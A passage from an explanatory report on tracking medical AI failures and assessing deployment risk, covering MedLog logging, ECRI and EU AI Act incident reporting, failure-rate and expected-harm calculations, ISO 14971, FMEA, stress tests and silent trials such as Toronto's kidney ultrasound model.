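Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose to record every use of a model, whether or not anything goes wrong. Each entry in their system, MedLog, has nine fields:

1. a header with the time and an identifier
2. the model and its version
3. the person or program that used it
4. the patient or other subject
5. the inputs
6. intermediate steps
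7. the output
8. what happened afterwards, where the hospital can establish it
9. feedback from users

A log like this supplies the missing denominator and can also reveal failures that nobody at the bedside could see. In the intensive care unit of Bern's university hospital, a model warns staff when a patient's circulation is about to fail. One of its inputs is blood lactate, which staff measure from time to time. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the model's average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

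The score fell because its data were old, not because the patient was healthier, yet the drop could reassure staff. A nurse would have no reason to report a low score. The developers had tested for this effect before launch but found only a small one, because their test left out moments when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing.

Noori and colleagues matched weather records with a log of 2.9 million predictions of whether patients at Mount Sinai in New York would miss an appointment. During severe weather, patients missed more appointments, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from an already low 0.646. Because the log also covered ordinary days, the researchers could compare the model's performance with and without severe weather, which they could not have done using only complaints about wrong predictions on stormy days.

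Without patient outcomes, which may arrive late or be stored in another system, the log shows how often a model ran but not how often it was wrong. It is also hard to tell from the log whether the model's output caused what happened next. In Bern, staff ordered more lactate tests after an alarm, but they may have noticed for themselves that the patient was getting worse.

### Voluntary reports and public databases

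ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has collected reports on medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI expanded it to include errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they inform manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

The investigation is the network's main advantage over MAUDE, where the manufacturer's account often goes unchecked. The network covers devices as well as tools that help with notes or answer clinicians' questions. But it relies on someone recognising that AI played a part.

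ECRI has since said it will work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices in use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told buyers to agree on how to spot failures and who may switch a device off.

The AI Incident Database covers all industries and accepts submissions from the public. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. One scheme records the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each entry as "known"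 or "potential", which reflects how little the public usually learns about the cause. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so counts by cause cover only the classified entries.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower definition. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report infrastructure disruptions within two days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

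The European Commission's reporting template has fields for the product's identification number, its software and firmware versions, the dates the incident began, ended and was discovered, and the likely cause. The definitive cause can follow in a final report. The version numbers are an improvement on most of the records discussed here. The template covers the conditions of use in less detail than an OECD framework, which includes the context in which people used the system, how independently it acted, and whether people relied on it too much.

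Sidhu and colleagues also note that when one model harms many people, or the same fault recurs at many sites, it is unclear whether to count one incident or many. If an outdated risk model delayed treatment for 50 patients in ten hospitals, the total could be one, ten or 50, depending on the counting rule. A comparison between two databases means little unless both use the same rule.

The schemes differ most in what starts a record and whether they count ordinary uses.

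| Scheme | What starts a record | Near misses | Number of uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAUDE | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction, or a voluntary report | Some | No |
| Case review proposed by Mui and colleagues | Staff or monitoring detect an AI-related problem | Yes | No |
| MedLog | The model runs | Only if someone identifies them in the log | Yes |
| ECRI's network | Someone sends a report | Yes | No |
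| AI Incident Database | Someone alleges harm or near harm | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm occurs | No | No |

Babic and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about any substantial change in a device's training data or in the conditions in which people use it. This would put deployment conditions on record before anyone was hurt. But a manufacturer may not know that those conditions have changed. The Mayo Clinic's own team traced the missing troponin results, which a distant vendor might not have done.

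### Cost, liability and under-reporting

Logging every use produces a lot of data. In Bern, a model that ran every five minutes produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, more than 1,000 per patient. Noori and colleagues propose keeping a compact record of every use and full details only for a sample, or for cases that look risky. This seems a sensible compromise, since the compact records are enough for a denominator. Security is a harder problem, because the records describe patients and staff, and an attacker could use detailed ones to copy the model or find out whose data trained it.

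A wider duty to report also costs money. If companies had to report every near miss, their staff would have to write the reports and the regulator's staff would have to read them. Sidhu and colleagues note a counterargument, that small harms can add up to a serious one that no single report would reveal. A log is probably a cheaper way to find patterns in frequent, minor errors, and detailed reports are better kept for events that need an investigation.

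Fear of being sued discourages candid reporting. A record that a clinician dismissed a correct warning could help a hospital improve its alerts, but a patient's lawyer could also use it as evidence. In a MedLog pilot with tetanus patients in Vietnam, for example, the system recorded whether clinicians "handled" or "ignored" each alert. Noori and colleagues propose keeping the log separate from the legal medical record, though that alone may not keep it out of court. Mui and colleagues point out that American hospitals can get legal protection for case reviews if they hold them within a recognised patient safety system. This protection encourages staff to speak openly, but it can also keep the findings from patients and other hospitals unless the hospital shares a version without names.

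Fear of blame reduces reporting even when no lawsuit is likely. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) lists a culture of blame among the year's main threats to patient safety. About half of all patient safety events go unreported, according to government figures cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). The share is probably higher for AI errors, because staff must realise both that the output was wrong and that it came from an AI system.

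As with TruDi, a rise in ECRI's totals after August 2026 could reflect more reporting rather than more failures. Automatic logs are less affected because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but they can't replace human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services had engineers and monitoring tools built to detect faults, which few hospital wards have.

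## Using recorded conditions to assess risk before deployment

Incident reports and logs show the conditions under which systems have failed. A hospital can test a similar system under those conditions before installing it. If the hospital also measures how common each condition is among its own patients, it can estimate how often the system will fail there.

### From a list of conditions to a failure rate

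The calculation weights the failure rate under each condition by how common that condition is:

Overall failure rate = sum, over all conditions, of (share of uses under the condition × failure rate under it)

In a hypothetical example, eye-screening software misses 3% of disease cases in good photographs and 15% in poor ones. Poor photographs make up 20% of the total at clinic A and 40% at clinic B.

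| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses on good photographs | 80% × 3% = 2.4% | 60% × 3% = 1.8% |
| Misses on poor photographs | 20% × 15% = 3.0% | 40% × 15% = 6.0% |
| Disease missed overall | 5.4% | 7.8% |

Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the same software misses 54 in clinic A and 78 in clinic B. The calculation also shows what to fix first. If clinic B darkened its rooms and reduced the share of poor photographs to a fifth, it would miss 24 fewer patients. With a new model that halved the misses on good photographs, it would miss only nine fewer.

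The clinic can estimate the share of each kind of photograph by checking a few hundred of its own. The failure rate for each kind has to come from tests on photographs of that kind. Incident reports can't provide either number, but they can help the clinic decide which conditions to list.

The shares must be measured among the people the failure could affect. The software can miss the disease only in patients who have it, so the clinic needs the share of its sick patients who have poor photographs. That share can be higher than the share among all patients. At the German diabetes centre, about 23% of the patients without an IDx-DR result had moderate or severe disease, compared with 16% of the rest. If poor photographs in clinic A followed the same pattern, 26% of its sick patients would have them, and the software would miss the disease in 6.2% of sick patients instead of 5.4%.

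Conditions also occur together, but the sum works only if each use falls into exactly one category. Two yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a photograph is dark and whether it is blurred, make four categories, and ten conditions make 1,024, which is too many to test. A team can test each condition alone and add the few combinations it has reason to worry about. It may then underestimate the risk, because a photograph that is both dark and blurred can be unreadable even if either fault alone would do little damage.

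### Adding severity

A failure rate is only half of a risk. European device law and the main international standard both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, explain. They object to judging a model by accuracy alone, because accuracy gives a missed disease and a false alarm the same weight. Their alternative is to estimate the expected harm:

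Expected harm = missed cases × harm of a miss + false alarms × harm of a false alarm

Suppose clinic A screens 10,000 people and considers a lower referral threshold. Misses would fall from 54 to 30, while false alarms would rise from 900 to 1,800. The clinic would get about 38 extra false alarms for each extra case found, so the lower threshold is better only if a miss does more than about 38 times as much harm as a false alarm. Clinicians and patients have to judge that ratio, because it can't be determined from test data. In Haimerl and Reich's calculations, changing the ratio tenfold raised the overall risk by up to 196%.

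The estimate should also include the chance that nobody corrects the mistake in time. If a nurse notices a third of the 54 misses and sends those patients to a specialist anyway, 36 remain uncorrected. The chance that a mistake goes uncorrected is the hardest number to get before launch, because it depends on how staff treat the output in practice.

### Why rare conditions need their own tests

Suppose a system encounters a condition 300 times in testing and never fails. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a rate above 1% is unlikely, but a rate just below 1% is still quite possible. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n.

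Lin and colleagues found that public FDA summaries gave a sample size for 323 of 691 AI devices, with a median of 300. A condition present in 2% of uses would appear about six times in a sample that size, and success in all six would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% under that condition. The developer would need about 15,000 ordinary cases for the condition to appear 300 times.

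Waiting for enough cases with a rare deployment condition can take years. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran for six months, with its output hidden, on all 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital's heart services. A condition present in 2% of them would have appeared about 21 times. Even if the model never failed in those cases, its failure rate under that condition could still be 13%.

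To avoid the wait, the developer can run a targeted test, either searching archives for 300 cases with the condition or creating them by blurring good images or deleting inputs. The results then need reweighting to match how often the condition occurs at each clinic. In a test set with equal numbers of good and poor photographs, the invented software would miss 9% of disease, which is not the rate at either clinic. Artificial faults may also be easier or harder for the software to handle than real ones, so at least some genuine cases are worth including.

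### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* divides the process into six stages:

1. Risk analysis: the manufacturer identifies hazards and estimates the probability and severity of the harm they could cause.
2. Risk evaluation: it compares each risk with limits it has set for the device.
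3. Risk control: it reduces the risks that exceed those limits.
4. Overall evaluation: it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Report: it documents the process.
6. Production and afterwards: it collects experience from use and revises its estimates.

According to *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, the standard ranks the controls in the third stage, with safer design first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then safety information for users. The consumer ECG device that reported a "normal" rhythm to people having heart attacks relied on the weakest control, a statement on the label that it did not detect heart attacks.

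ISO 14971 can cover any deployment condition that the manufacturer thinks of, including a hurried user. But *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* points out that the standard doesn't apply to clinical decision-making or define an acceptable level of risk. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard correctly and disagree about whether the same fault is an acceptable risk.

The standard also doesn't cover machine learning specifically. AAMI, an American standards body, filled part of that gap in 2022 with a guide called 34971, which the FDA recognises. *AI in imaging* quotes the guide's warning that the real-world experience normally used to estimate risk "is lacking" for AI devices. Haimerl and Reich add that the guide describes extra hazards of machine learning but doesn't explain how to include risk when evaluating a model.

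A record of failures by deployment condition would supply some of the experience needed to assess risk before deployment. The radiology group in *State of the AI* already writes a hazard analysis for each algorithm it builds for its own use, and later checks its probability estimates against monitoring data.

### Scoring failures in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to do the first stage. A team goes through the workflow step by step, asks what could go wrong at each, and gives every possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a worked example for an AI system, which includes these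 failures:

| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty AI output leads a clinician to misread the data | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| The input is improper | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The data arrive in the wrong format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The scores are judgements, and two look too optimistic. A detection score of 2 assumes that clinicians will usually notice a faulty output, but in the German mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. With a detection score of 6, the priority would be 360, the highest in the table. The wrong data format gets the lowest priority, presumably because the team expected the software to reject such a file, but at a hospital in Toronto, software accepted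 files in an unfamiliar format and produced useless predictions.

Recorded failures can correct scores like these, but they can't turn the priority number into a probability because the scales are only rankings. A common fault that is easy to spot can get the same number as a rare one that nobody would notice, and the two need different remedies.

### Audits and stress tests

An FMEA starts from failures the team can imagine. The medical algorithmic audit, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2022, also works backwards from mistakes the model has made. The auditors define the intended use and map how a failure could reach a patient. They then collect the model's documents and data, test the model, examine its errors and decide what has to change. *Beyond ideals* explains that audits of this kind report the datasets, test results, plans for reducing risk, final decisions and any later changes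 to the system.

Examining errors can reveal a condition that nobody had listed. Say a model misses 20 fractures in a test, and eight of those X-rays show a metal implant. If only 5% of all the X-rays in the test show one, implants are clearly a problem, and the auditors can collect more such images to measure how much implants raise the miss rate.

A stress test exposes the model to difficult conditions on purpose. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend several that a developer can run before any clinician relies on the system:

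- Remove inputs in different patterns, and check that the system falls back on the data it still has.
- Measure performance separately for relevant groups of patients.
- Train on older records and test on newer ones.
- Train at one hospital and test at another.
- Check whether the system can recognise cases that are too uncertain for it to judge, and decline them.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds scans distorted by metal and anatomy unlike any in the training data.

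The pattern of missing data matters as much as the amount. Deleting a tenth of all blood results at random does not reproduce the gaps on a ward, where staff test the patients they worry about and skip the others. The test of the circulation model in Bern left out such gaps and so underestimated the effect of old lactate results.

### Local validation and the silent trial

In a local validation, a hospital runs the model on its own past records. This can take days rather than months, and it shows how well the model performs on the hospital's patients and how many alerts a given threshold would produce. But past records are tidier than live ones. A blood result that reached the ward four hours late may appear in the archive at the time of the blood draw, as if staff already had it then.

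A silent trial avoids this problem by using live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in the usual test, on a random fifth of the original images. When the team ran it on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

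The team suspected that the model did poorly on the new patients because they were younger, had obstructions more often on the right side, or had images that looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression slightly alters an image, usually too little for a person to see, and the model had apparently come to depend on those alterations. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

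The model was still not ready for use, because it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the healthy kidneys. The team retrained it on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which it had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

Kwong and colleagues also compared groups of patients in the second trial and cited the model's sensitivity of above 90% in every group as support for its safety, but the groups were too small to support that conclusion. The model caught all six obstructions among girls, for example, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could again be as high as 39%.

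A silent trial can't show what happens when staff start to use the output, because they don't see it during the trial. An NHS team that ran chest X-ray software this way points out that the design removed any risk of automation bias (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). The design also meant that the team could not measure that bias. The silent run of Epic's sepsis model at Tufts counted false alerts but did not show what share of them busy nurses would have dismissed.

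The table shows how far each method reaches.

| Method | Conditions it can reveal before use | What still appears only in live use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 14971 and FMEA | Any that the team thinks of, but only as an estimate | How often they occur, and any that nobody thought of |
| Algorithmic audit | Those that past errors have in common | Errors on data unlike those in the audit; reliance and workload |
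| Stress test | Missing inputs, noise, unusual patients | Faults that the simulation doesn't imitate; reliance and workload |
| Local validation | Local patients, prevalence and equipment | Late or broken data feeds; reliance and workload |
| Silent trial | All of those in the row above, plus live data feeds, file formats and alert numbers | Reliance, ignored alerts, extra work, and the model's own effect on outcomes |

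Some of the items in the last column can be assessed before deployment. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how users respond to deliberately wrong advice and how they behave when the system withholds advice. These tests can show that staff follow bad advice, but they can't reproduce working conditions ten hours into a shift. The hospital should also decide in advance who verifies an output and who may overrule it. The most cautious next step is to launch on one ward and have someone track how long verification takes and how many outputs nobody has dealt with.

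Silent trials still lack agreed standards. CANAIRI, an international project, is writing them and aims to widen the trials to include human factors, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*.

### What American and European rules require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to manage risk continuously and to link that work to clinical evaluation and post-market surveillance, but it does not prescribe a method (*Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*). Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and the benefits must outweigh the remaining risks.

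The EU's AI Act adds requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices. The version adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to such devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028.

Since 2 February 2026, the US FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard that requires manufacturers to manage risk while they develop and make a device. Manufacturers still don't need a clinical study for every new device. Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues examined, 668 reached the market through the 510(k) process, which compares a new device with an earlier one that may itself have had little clinical testing. About a third of AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI. The FDA issued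 draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, but guidance is not binding.

These rules apply mainly to manufacturers. Neither FDA clearance nor the European device regulation requires each hospital to test the product on its own patients, although many of the conditions that matter exist only at individual hospitals. England has a separate standard for organisations that use health software, DCB0160, which calls for a written safety case. The NHS chest X-ray team used the results of its silent run to prepare one.

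### How many devices report an assessment

Public records suggest that few devices come with an assessment a hospital could use. Lin and colleagues counted what the FDA's summaries of the 691 devices contained:

| Information in the summary | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety assessment | 195 | 28.2% |
| Number of test sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Results for separate groups of patients | 60 | 8.7% |
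| Possible risks to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Possible user errors | 30 | 4.3% |
| A randomised trial | 6 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes | 3 | 0.4% |

A manufacturer may have done an assessment that its summary leaves out, so these figures are a lower limit on the work done, but they are a fair measure of what a buyer can find out. Even the 28.2% overstates attention to deployment conditions, because some of these assessments mainly covered matters such as electrical safety and skin irritation from materials.

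Results by patient group were reported for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% of older devices, but safety assessments were reported for only 13.4%, down from 36.8%.

### Does assessment before use prevent harm?

There is no good evidence yet that checking for recorded conditions before deployment reduces patient harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call the evidence that governance does so "limited", and they cite no study that compared injuries in hospitals with and without these checks.

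There is also little research on AI after development. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. Few of these followed a system in live use, and most of the evidence from live use came from rich countries and from radiology. The search excluded hospitals' unpublished reports, which probably contain some of the relevant experience.

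The closest thing to a comparison comes from Ren and colleagues, who used their model to estimate the chance that a typical radiology device with no reported problems would be recalled within a year. The estimate was 3.7% for a device with a clinical study (credible interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% for one without (1.6% to 16.8%), and the intervals mostly overlap. A recall also doesn't mean that a patient was injured, and manufacturers that pay for studies may be more careful in other ways.

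The Toronto trial gives more direct support, because it found a serious fault before any patient was exposed to it. It is less certain how much harm this prevented, because a model that flags every infant for surgery would have been obviously wrong within days, and the doctors would probably have stopped using it. A silent trial is likely to prevent more harm when the fault is subtle, such as a score that is too low for a tenth of patients, but a subtle fault takes more cases to find.

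### Objections

Many failures repeat. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* names four kinds that are documented well enough to be expected: bias, poor performance at new sites, decline after launch, and problems with how people use the output. But a list of past failures may not predict the next one. The file format in Toronto was not a commonly suspected cause, and no incident report would have prepared Cruise for a pedestrian thrown into its car's path.

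A log of failures can also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. This chance is about equal to the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If a hospital has logged 50 failures and five causes appear only once, about one failure in ten will come from a cause not yet on the list. The estimate assumes that the log is a fair sample and that conditions stay the same. A software update can change those conditions, so an assessment of the old version may no longer apply. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 44.9% of AI radiology devices had received a new software version.

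A stronger objection is that small hospitals lack the means. The Toronto team included computer scientists and urologists, and a separate research team recorded the predictions. A small hospital may also have too few patients. One that treats 20 people with sepsis a month needs 15 months to collect 300 cases.

Hospitals could divide the work. Vendors or large hospitals can test how often the system fails under each condition and share the results, so a small hospital only has to measure how common each condition is on its own wards. If it checks 200 photographs and finds that 20% are poor, the true share is probably within about six percentage points of that figure. Sites may define "poor" differently, so those who share results also need to publish example images or exact definitions. A small hospital should still run the system silently for a few weeks to find broken data feeds, which often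 show up quickly.

Assessments can also become a formality. A 2026 review cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin found 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care organisations, many of them hard to apply in practice. A team can fill in an FMEA so that every number stays below the limit, and ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer choose that limit, even a generous one. The best protection is to write down before the test what result would stop the launch and who has the authority to stop it. Hospitals can also restrict a system to the conditions in which it has passed testing, much as an operational design domain restricts a robotaxi.

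Finally, delaying deployment can also harm people. Suppose a system would prevent two serious injuries a month and a silent trial takes three months. The delay allows six injuries that the system would have prevented. If the trial has a one-in-ten chance of finding a dangerous fault, it prevents more injuries than it allows, on average, only if that fault would have injured more than 60 people before anyone noticed. That is a lot of injuries for a single hospital, so a system with a large and proven benefit may deserve a short trial, but few systems have such a benefit. The AI stethoscope did not increase detection of heart failure across a whole practice, and the Kenyan trial did not establish that AI Consult improved recovery. If a system is expected to prevent only one injury every five months, the same delay allows 0.6 injuries, and a fault that would have injured seven people justifies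 it. A hospital can shorten the delay by running the silent trial while it trains its staff, which it has to do before launch anyway.
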